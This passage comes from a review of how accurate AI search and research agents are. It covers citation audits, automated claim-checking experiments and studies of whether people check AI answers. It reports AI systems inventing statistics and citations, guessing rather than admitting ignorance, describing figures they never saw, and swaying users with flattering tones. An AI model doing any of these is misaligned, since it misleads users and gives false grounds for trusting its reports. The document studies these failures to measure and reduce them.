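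The number of questions is uncertain too. Onweller and colleagues state that they used 130, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions per model and fit 30 or a multiple of 30. If each model answered only 30, a few unusual reports could shift its score by several points.

### More searches and weaker support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many times two models could call their search tools, from 2 calls to 150, and measured the share of citations that supported their claims:

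| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while links remained live and relevant more than 92% of the time. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with many passages in its input mixes up which page each fact came from.

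That is plausible, but the scoring method could produce some of the same pattern. A model that has searched more can write sentences that combine several sources, and the software tests each source alone. It may also write longer passages with one citation at the end. Separating these explanations would require scoring the same reports with each sentence's sources taken together. The paper also omits the number of citations behind each percentage, which matters most for GPT-5.4's sudden drop between 100 and 150 calls.

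The result is still a reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of reliability, but it does not show that more searching makes answers less true. An agent that reads 50 pages may reach a better conclusion than one that reads two, even if it cites the wrong page for more of its sentences.

### Separate scores for research reports

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, gives research reports one score for factual accuracy and another for citation quality. It contains 100 tasks based on requests from Perplexity's users. Each task has about 39 criteria, which 26 specialists, including doctors and lawyers, helped write. A language model decides whether a report meets each criterion.

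The systems ranked in nearly the same order on accuracy and citations. Both scores come from Gemini 3 Pro. The table also gives the overall score from each of three judges.

| System | Factual accuracy | Citation quality | Overall, Gemini 3 Pro | Overall, GPT-5.2 | Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | 67.9 | 64.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity with Opus 4.5 | 62.9 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
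| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 56.2 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 51.4 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 39.7 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |

The factual accuracy score in the first column mostly measures how many of the facts expected in a good report are stated correctly, not the share of the report's claims that are true. A report that contains no errors but leaves out half of these facts gets about half the points. On average, only 0.4 of the roughly 20 accuracy criteria per task penalize something false, so a report can add false claims that no criterion covers without losing points. The citation score mainly rewards citing primary documents, which is different from testing whether each citation supports its claim.

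*DREAM* (2026) shows more clearly that factual accuracy and citation faithfulness can differ. It tested Smolagents Open Deep Research, an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent scored 58.15 for factuality but only 4.78 for citation integrity, because it rarely linked its claims to particular sources. A check of whether cited sources support each claim would flag most of such a report, including its many true claims.

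Changing the judge shifted *DRACO*'s scores by more than most of the gaps between systems. Perplexity's best system scored 50.4 with one judge and 75.5 with another. When the same judge graded the reports again, scores varied by only a few tenths of a point, so a small margin of error in such a table reflects the judge's consistency, not its accuracy.

All three judges ranked the top four systems in the same order, but OpenAI's o3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge and lower with the other two. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two plain Claude models scores 10 and 12 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro did, but its scores for the other systems were at most 5 points higher. This fits the finding that related models share errors, though one set of scores is weak evidence of favouritism.

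Perplexity also has an interest in the result, since its own product came first. Some design choices worked against that product. The company picked requests where its users had been dissatisfied, and it sent a task's criteria back for revision if its own system scored above 90%. But the tasks follow the mix of requests that Perplexity receives, and the company ran the Claude models with search tools rather than through Anthropic's research product.

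### Where errors enter a report

These audits all judge the finished text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, an August 2026 study, instead traces unsupported sentences in the reports of three open-source research systems back to the agent that introduced the mistake. In each system, searcher agents condense what they find, researcher agents write notes from those summaries, and an orchestrator writes the report.

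The method tests each agent against its own input. A language model looks in the input for text that supports a sentence in the agent's output. If there is none, the agent has made the claim up. If there is, the model checks whether the agent preserved the citations. When an agent has made no mistake, the method repeats the test on the agent that supplied its input.

The final reports supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. For AI-Q, the agents that made the most mistakes were not the ones that caused the most errors in the report:

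| Agent in AI-Q | Sentences with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copying passages from one page | 3.8% | None reported |
| Searcher, summarizing several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

This is partly because many of the researchers' notes never reach the report. The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first mistake. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method records only the orchestrator's mistake.

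The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were lost or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original pages, so its low score is weak evidence of whether the content was sound. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were claims that the input did not support. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality, so that measure did not reveal the problem.

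TrajectoryKit ran on a smaller model than the other two orchestrators, which may explain the inventions, but *Who is the Agent to Blame?* did not test the same system with different models. On 50 sentences, the method's verdict matched the human annotators' agreed verdict 76% of the time.

Two changes to AI-Q each raised the share of supported claims from about 64.5% to just under 70%, with little change in the quality score. In one, the orchestrator read passages copied from the pages instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, it was instructed not to use information without a citation. The standard error of each figure was about four points, so the gains could be partly chance. The first change makes sense because, as the table shows, copying from one page was the step that produced the fewest mistakes. Checking the notes before the orchestrator reads them might catch some invented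 information, but it would miss the citations that the orchestrator loses later.

### Earlier audits in law and medicine

Two older audits are still widely quoted. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions, when some legal publishers were promising hallucination-free citations. Between 17% and 33% of each tool's answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. SourceCheckup, a medical study published in 2025, found that 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so these rates are not current. Invented sources have become less common now that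 most tools search the web, but tools still frequently cite real sources that do not support their claims. The 94.8% support rate for health claims in Google's overviews suggests progress since SourceCheckup, but the questions and methods differ too much to measure it.

### How often recent models guess

Most of these audits tested models from 2025 or early 2026. More recent results cover a related weakness, models' tendency to guess when they do not know the answer. This matters for search tools because a model can still answer from memory when its search finds nothing useful.

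The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on more than 40 topics. When it launched the test, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The company's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

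A model can lower this rate by admitting that it does not know. Results from autumn 2026 show that advanced models differ widely in how much they guess. The company's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from late October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

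A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, though. On an earlier version of the results page, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The highest accuracy, 67%, belonged to Claude Fable 5.1. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly depends on both figures:

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model with 67% accuracy would be wrong on about 19% of all questions at a rate of 59%, and on less than 4% at a rate of 11%. These pairs are illustrative, but they show how much a model could reduce its wrong answers by abstaining.

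In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Some of the questions are public, and a model could have learned them in training. This has probably not distorted the results much, because across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

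The test indicates which models are more likely to guess when they do not know an answer, and a citation added afterwards can make such a guess look researched. It does not predict how often a search tool will be wrong, because the tool can look up facts that its model does not know.

### What audits can and cannot establish

Audits are better at comparing systems than at measuring a general error rate. When the same judge grades two systems on the same questions, a strict rule or a bad reference answer affects both, though not always equally. An absolute figure, such as 11% or 33% of claims, depends on the audit's questions and its definition of support, so it may not apply to a company's own documents.

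An audit also describes a product only as it was during the test. The Decoder notes that Google can give different overviews for identical searches made seconds apart. A large sample averages out this variation, but it cannot account for later changes to the model.

An outside audit cannot measure citation faithfulness, because the auditor cannot see which sources the system used. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have read other parts of the cited pages, or pages it did not list.

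SimpleQA tests factual accuracy at scale with short questions that have known answers, a format that excludes most of what people want from a research report. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of long reports. Its judge picks out claims that could change its assessment, checks the cited pages and then runs a limited search for other evidence. The judge preferred the same report as people did in 69 of 80 pairs. That is good agreement, but people can prefer a report that contains errors they have not noticed.

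Most audits also do not compare AI tools with what people would otherwise have used. The Decoder points out that Oumi's results do not show whether users would have found better answers through ordinary search results, which contain mistakes too. Xu and colleagues did not study whether errors in the overviews changed what anyone believed.

An organisation that wants to know its error rate therefore has to audit its own system. If about 10% of claims are false, it needs to check roughly 380 randomly chosen claims against good evidence to estimate the rate to within three percentage points. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs to check about 300 claims and find no errors. Claims from the same answer are often wrong together, so the sample should come from many answers.

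## Experiments on automated checking

Audits count the errors in finished answers. To measure the effect of a checking stage, researchers have to add one to a system and count the errors before and after. The results depend heavily on what the program checks. Some programs test only whether a cited page exists, while others judge the content of every claim.

### Whether a cited page exists

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined about 23,000 links from answers that ten models and research agents had given to research questions. A program requested each address. If no page came back, it looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A dead link with a saved copy must once have worked, so it counted as stale. A dead link without one counted as invented. The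 invented share ranged from 3% to 13%, as these eight systems illustrate:

| System | Dead links | Invented links |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
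| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had no stale links, which suggests that they wrote some addresses from memory. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent were stale, so they probably came from real search results. The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the 10.7% figure mostly reflects that agent.

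Rao and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, but some may be too high because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are not current.

The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests links. The models answered 435 questions and could replace any link that failed before they finished:

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Reduction |
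|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6-fold |

The final rates are probably a little too low. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate. Another table in the paper, covering every link the models proposed, lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented. Even so, the improvement is large, and the tool is only 83 lines of code.

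A model also has to act on the result. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, for up to 14 rounds. In the end, 7.5% of its links were dead.

These results don't show whether the cited pages support the claims or whether the claims are true. The tool accepts any address that returns a page, so a model can replace a dead link with a live page that does not contain the claim. If a model invents both a statistic and an address for it, replacing only the address leaves the invented statistic in place and makes it look better sourced. In Onweller and colleagues' audit of research reports, most links worked, but many of the cited pages did not support the claim.

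### Rules for names and numbers

A program can check some content without judging meaning if the evidence is a set of records. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tried this with advice on credit cards. Ordinary software calculated the best cards for a household's spending, and a language model explained the result. For each claim, the model also had to list the records, names and numbers it relied on. A program then applied four rules:

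1. The cited record exists.
2. The names are on an approved list.
3. The numbers match the records exactly.
4. The record is of the right type, so that a claim about a fee, for example, cites a record about fees.

On the first attempt, 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's broke at least one rule. A claim could break a rule without being wrong, so these are not error rates. For example, the program rejected "2400.0" where the record had "2400.00". Most of the failures that remained after a repair attempt involved the fourth rule. The program can also miss real errors because it checks only the model's list. A wrong number in the explanation passes if the model leaves it off that list.

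The system then returned the failed claims to the model with the reasons for rejection. The share of claims that passed rose from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude. But the average number of passing claims per answer fell from 7.15 to 6.67 for Claude, and by 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's percentage improved because it made fewer claims. An evaluation that reports only the share of claims passing a check can therefore make a loss of information look like a gain in accuracy. A second round of repairs did not clearly benefit Claude.

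### How claim-by-claim checking began

Most answers are free text, and checking them requires a verifier that can judge meaning. FActScore (2023) introduced splitting an answer into small claims and checking each one, and used this method to score biographies that models had written. SAFE (2024) extended the method to long answers on many subjects, with a verifier that searches for evidence. Both were designed to measure accuracy, while Chain-of-Verification (2023) aimed to improve the answer. In that method, a model writes a draft, plans questions that would test it, answers them and revises the draft.

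Current checking stages combine these ideas by splitting an answer into claims, looking up evidence for each and rewriting the ones that fail. Most evaluations of these systems treat the verifier's verdicts as correct, so they count neither its false alarms nor the errors it misses. A study of cardiology answers is unusual because people checked every claim the verifier flagged and a sample of those it accepted.

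### A check on cardiology answers

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, wrote 160 questions about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. Of these, 100 described a patient and 60 asked about facts such as thresholds for treatment. A doctor reviewed and approved every question. The system then worked in five stages:

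1. **Generation.** GPT-5.4 answered the question from memory in six or seven sentences. Its instructions told it to be specific and not to hedge.
2. **Decomposition.** GPT-4.1 mini split the answer into claims and separated general claims about guidelines from statements about the patient.
3. **Retrieval.** For each general claim, a search found the five closest passages in the guidelines.
4. **Verification.** GPT-4.1 mini compared the claim with those passages and marked it supported, refuted or unverifiable.
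5. **Correction.** GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix the refuted claims, and the system checked the new version. It repeated this up to three times.

The study deliberately gave the first stage no access to the guidelines so that errors would occur naturally. It therefore tests the checking stage on answers a model wrote from memory, and a system that retrieves documents first would make different mistakes.

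The researchers compared four versions of the search, running each three times and producing 1,920 final answers (160 × 4 × 3). Within a run, all four versions checked the same initial answer, so a single error could be counted four times. The whole study cost about $52.

### What the flags contained

On the first check, the verifier marked 606 claims as refuted. The researchers went through all of them, and the doctor confirmed the ones they classed as real errors:

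| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A real error, which contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| Consistent with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| Correct according to another source, with no direct contradiction in the guideline | 50 |
| Based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

The verifier's flag precision was 47%, meaning that 47% of the errors it flagged were real. Counting every flag as an error would have given a total about twice the number of real errors it flagged.

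The 284 flags covered 59 distinct errors, which recurred across searches and runs. Most were small distortions of real guidance. A number was wrong in 42% of them, and in 24% the answer changed the strength of the advice or got its logic wrong, such as by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only 10% cited a part of the guideline for something it did not contain. The verifier had to catch these small differences using five short passages, which helps explain why it was so often wrong.

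Flag precision was highest, at 50.6%, when the search covered only the guideline and section that the question came from. The researchers knew which section to search because they had written the questions from it, but a doctor with a real patient may not know where to look.

GPT-5.4 then judged the same 606 claims against the same passages as a second verifier. It agreed with the first verifier on 234 of the 284 real errors, but also on 113 of the 235 claims that the first verifier had wrongly refuted. If the system had acted only when both verifiers agreed, it would have flagged 383 claims, 61% of them real errors, and missed 50 real errors that the first verifier had caught. The second verifier helps, but less than an independent one would, because the two often misread the same claims.

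### Recall in one run and in three

A single run of each version of the search caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors on average, and three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. More than half of the errors that a version caught were found in only one of its three runs. Masimov and colleagues recommend running the check three times where recall matters, since the extra runs cost only a few cents per question.

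The 59 errors are only those that at least one of the 12 combinations of search and run flagged. Errors that every run missed are left out, which makes the verifier's recall look better than it was.

On the other hand, checking one fixed answer three times may help much less than the jump from about 40% to 75% suggests, because each run appears to have started with a newly written answer. If GPT-5.4 gave a wrong threshold in one run and the right one in the next, the verifier had no error to catch the second time. Some of the apparent misses are therefore differences between answers rather than verifier failures.

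### Errors that the corrections added

Of the 59 distinct errors, 38 were fully corrected and eight became weaker claims that were easier to defend. Six remained unresolved, and the other seven had worse or mixed outcomes.

The false alarms also caused harm. The 235 wrongly refuted claims came from 75 distinct statements, and rewriting turned 15 of these correct statements into errors, a correction harm of 20%. The rewriting model was instructed to fix a problem that did not exist, and it could do so only by changing something that was right. In other cases it made a correct claim vaguer until the verifier no longer flagged it, which is safer but leaves the reader with less information.

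At the end of the process, the verifier still refuted 76 claims. On inspection, 49 of these were real errors and 27 had never been wrong. Corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%), and most of the rest were original errors that the system had failed to fix.

The verifier had no remaining objections to 96–99% of the final answers, depending on the version of the search. This is a poor measure of success, because objections also stop when a claim becomes vague or when the verifier misses an error in the revised claim.

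### How far the errors fell

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the system reduced false content "by roughly an order of magnitude". They compare 284 false claims in the first answers with 32 final answers that contained an error, or 1.7% of the total. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one answer can contain several false claims. The number of false claims fell from 284 to 49, a reduction of 83%, or nearly sixfold.

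Both numbers also cover only errors that the verifier flagged. To estimate how many it had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts. Two of the 89 claims that the second verifier had also accepted were wrong, as were three of the 11 that it had disputed. For example, one answer put the threshold for a type of rapid heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute, but the guideline's figure is 170.

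Since disputed claims were rare, the researchers weighted the two groups by their true shares and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Across all 14,274 accepted claims, they projected 452 further errors, with a range of 95 to 963.

Most of these errors probably reached the final answers. The system rewrote an answer only if it contained a refuted claim, and with 606 flags in all, at least 1,314 of the 1,920 answers had none. If all the missed errors persisted, the totals would be as follows. This estimate uses the study's figures, but Masimov and colleagues did not make it themselves:

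| | First answers | Final answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that the verifier flagged | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| Errors among accepted claims | 452 (95 to 963) | 452 (95 to 963) | None, by assumption |
| All errors | 736 (379 to 1,247) | 501 (144 to 1,012) | 32% (19% to 62%) |

On this estimate, the check removed about a third of the errors. The verifier's recall, estimated from the same totals, was about 39%, with a range of 23% to 75%.

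The counts do not fully match. The paper reports 44 instances of correction harm in another analysis, but only 17 appear among the 49 final errors. The other 27 may have reached final answers without a flag, and including them would lower the reduction from 32% to 28%. The doctor's sample came only from claims marked supported, so every total omits errors among the unverifiable claims. The range is so wide because one doctor found only five errors.

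The 1.7% figure also underestimates the share of answers that contained an error. Answers had about seven accepted claims on average. If 3.2% of those claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about one answer in five would contain at least one error.

The check was still useful. It cost less than two cents per answer, and its measured rates put the break-even point in the error formula at about 1% false claims, well below the roughly 5% in the first answers. The two verifiers' disagreements are also a good way to choose claims for human review, since 27% of the disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2% of those both accepted. But a hospital that relied on the "order of magnitude" would probably be left with far more errors than it expected.

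### Models that check their own answers

The cardiology verifier had evidence that the generator lacked, but many systems have a model check its own answer from memory, which needs no document collection or second model. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this before giving a final answer. Their method, VeriFY, teaches a model to answer a question, write and answer a second question that tests the first answer, and then answer the original question again. If the first and last answers disagree, the model declines to answer.

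In one example, the model is asked who was US president when the *Peanuts* comic strip first appeared, in 1950. It first answers Dwight Eisenhower, then rewords the question and correctly answers Harry Truman. Because the two answers conflict, it replies that it does not know enough to answer, which prevents an error but also withholds the correct answer it had just found.

The training examples contain wrong answers like "Eisenhower", and a model that learned to imitate them could learn false facts. The researchers therefore excluded the wrong answers from what the model learned to reproduce, while keeping the questions and the comparisons. On trivia questions, the results for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, were:

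| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Training to refuse questions it had answered wrongly | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Answering several times and comparing the answers | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

VeriFY cut wrong answers by more than half and lost few right ones. For this model, comparing several answers worked almost as well, though it takes more computing per question. That method failed badly with some smaller models, such as Qwen2.5 3B, whose share of right answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8%.

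According to the paper's summary, VeriFY reduced false answers by 9.7% to 53.3%. On the trivia questions alone, the two versions that exclude wrong answers reduced false answers by 32% to 76%, depending on the model, so the summary's range must include other tests or be calculated differently. The models withheld these false answers, whereas the cardiology system tried to replace errors with correct claims.

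The method relies on a model's guesses varying, so, like other forms of abstention, it does little against mistakes that the model makes consistently. In Jin and colleagues' tests of small models on medical images, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, although each check took place in a new conversation, and about half of all verdicts were wrong. A check of one visible detail did better, withdrawing approval from 2,809 wrong answers but also from 1,064 right ones.

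Chain-of-Verification has the model answer each test question without seeing its first draft, which reduces the draft's influence. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested this on step-by-step solutions. Recall rose from 55% to 59%, with no increase in false alarms. The gain is small, as might be expected when the model has no new evidence.

### Whether a separate verifier does better

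Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, compared three verifiers on the same answers, which contained 40 claims. The answers came from a system that was asked about a ten-minute cartoon and cited a moment in the film for each claim. Some questions had false premises, such as asking about the color of a car when the film has no car.

The first verifier used a vision model to judge whether the image supported each claim. It approved all 40 claims, including one that described a car as blue when the image contained no car. The reasons it gave only repeated the claims.

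In the second check, the vision model described the image without seeing the claim, so it could not simply agree with it. The language model that had written the answers then compared the description with the claim. Its verdicts depended on the wording of the instructions. With strict instructions, it rejected all 40 claims, one of them because the claim mentioned a "squirrel" and the description a "squirrel character". With more lenient instructions, it accepted all 40.

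The third verifier kept the separate description but replaced the language model with a small entailment model. It flagged none of the 19 claims that answered ordinary factual questions and 11 of the 14 that answered questions with false premises. Kumar reports this as catching 79% of invented claims, but also checked the other three by hand and found them true, which would mean the verifier caught every invented claim. One of the three avoided the question by saying that a character was peeking out from behind a rock.

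The experiment is very small, and its tables give conflicting figures for how often the verifiers flagged claims. It also did not test the effect of using the same vision model to write both the descriptions from which the system drew its answers and the new descriptions used to check them. The vision model could mistake a rabbit for a squirrel both times, and the entailment model would then approve the claim. Still, the contrast with the first verifier is strong evidence that hiding the claim while collecting evidence can matter, and that a small model trained for the task can judge more consistently than a general one.

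Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested more capable models on 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors. The model that wrote them reviewed them in the original conversation and in a new one, and models from OpenAI and Google also reviewed them.

Starting a new conversation made little difference. The reviewer's F1 score, which combines recall and flag precision, was 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, and chance could explain the gap. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by the original model in a new conversation. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than both.

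One review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The findings of two reviews by the same model overlapped more than those of reviews by different models, which fits the evidence on correlated errors. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come simply from adding a better reviewer. Song also could not confirm that all the records of the original model's reviews were unedited, and excluded one set for that reason.

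A model's preference for its own work could be another reason to use a separate verifier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference would be a poor judge of whether its report needs another draft.

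A model's preference for its own work may depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less willing to accept corrections to their own drafts than a fresh model would be. A program had already verified the corrections. The models showed little or no preference for their own work. Bias is therefore a greater concern when a model judges the quality of free text than when a program can check whether an answer meets a requirement.

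### Planted errors in research papers

Reviewing a whole document is harder than checking a list of claims, because the reviewer has to decide what to check. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. In one, the introduction reported a 2.5-fold increase in speed while the results still gave 2.25. The evidence against each error remained in the paper, so a careful reader could have found the error without outside sources.

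Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed the papers. With ordinary instructions, they detected 12.1% of the errors. Neither detected any case in which the text reversed a trend, such as saying accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. They also scored papers generously, giving at least 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected with an average of 3.4.

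Detection rose to 22.2% with one added instruction, which was to compare numbers in the abstract with the results, and statements about figures with the figures themselves. This nearly doubled the rate with almost no extra effort, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. The instruction also named the kinds of error that Alharbi had planted, so it might help less with errors that nobody had anticipated.

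Providing the figures made detection worse, perhaps because the models had more material to get through. When the models had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not received. A review can therefore sound as if the model examined evidence it never received.

Pixtral Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and also judged whether each review had found the errors. A person rechecked 63 of its judgments and agreed with 92%, which makes the detection rates reasonably credible. However, Pixtral may have had an advantage in finding errors that it had proposed itself. Both models are well behind the best current models. The study also did not measure how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have found.

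### What each reduction measures

An experiment can report a large reduction because the check works well or because it counts only the errors that the check can see. In the table, "before" and "after" refer to the same measure with and without the check, or with a weaker and a stronger one:

| Source | What was measured | Before | After | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Dead links, in three models | 4.9% to 16.0% | 0.1% to 0.8% | The program that the models used to test links |
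| Gupta | Claude's claims that broke a rule | 47.9% | 45.7% | The program that had rejected the claims |
| Masimov and colleagues | Real errors that the verifier flagged | 284 | 49 | The researchers, with a doctor confirming the initial errors |
| Estimate from the same study | All errors, flagged or missed | 736 | 501 | The same people, plus a projection from the doctor's blind review of 100 claims |
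| Altinisik and colleagues | Wrong answers to trivia questions, Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 10.0% | Comparison with reference answers |
| Kumar | Invented claims that passed the check, first and third verifiers | 11 of 11 | 0 of 11 | The author, by hand |
| Song | Planted errors missed by two reviews, same model and mixed pair | 57.3% | 43.3% | A program that matched locations and keywords |
| Alharbi | Planted errors missed, ordinary and added instructions | 87.9% | 77.8% | Pixtral Large, with 63 judgments rechecked by a person |

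## Experiments with human checkers

Automated verifiers miss errors and raise false alarms, so a person often makes the final check. That person's recall, the share of false claims they catch, depends on what share of the false claims they check and what share of those they recognise as false. Most experiments measure only one of these two shares.

### How often people check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI answers at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. One person who didn't check explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that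 this habit misses errors that are hard to spot, such as a wrong date in an otherwise sensible sentence.

Browsing records show that people seldom open the sources an AI answer cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits. They clicked a search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview, and stopped browsing after 26%, compared with 16%.

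The 1% figure does not measure how often people check answers, because many searches don't need a check and someone who opens an ordinary search result may be doing one. The researchers also counted only the first three sources in each overview. The figure is consistent with the survey, since a person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they check "sometimes".

People may ignore references even when their task is to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates for references, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with some systems whose references the researchers had rated poorly. The systems date from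 July 2025, and twelve students are too few to rank them. The researchers also could not tell from cursor movements whether students skipped references because they already knew the answer.

Some people check answers by doing their own searches instead. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages that participants opened. 82 people consulted at least one non-AI source for every question, while 63 never consulted one. Links in the chatbot's answers made up about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited.

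Whether someone checked depended much more on the person than on the question. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check an answer elsewhere, but participants were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. The participants knew that the extension was recording them, had a search button on every page and earned a small bonus for accuracy, so they may have checked more than they normally would.

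Opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate. This is partly because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but the chatbot sometimes named Asian elephants, the subject of a better-known 2006 study. Several websites make the same mistake, so a quick search could seem to confirm the wrong answer.

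Participants who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall. However, they did no better on the questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so the tools may not be the reason.

The chatbot's tone may also matter. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave some participants a warm version that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" This tone did not change how often people checked the answers, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong one. The evidence is tentative because the warm version had no significant effect on accuracy.

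### How a citation can reduce scrutiny

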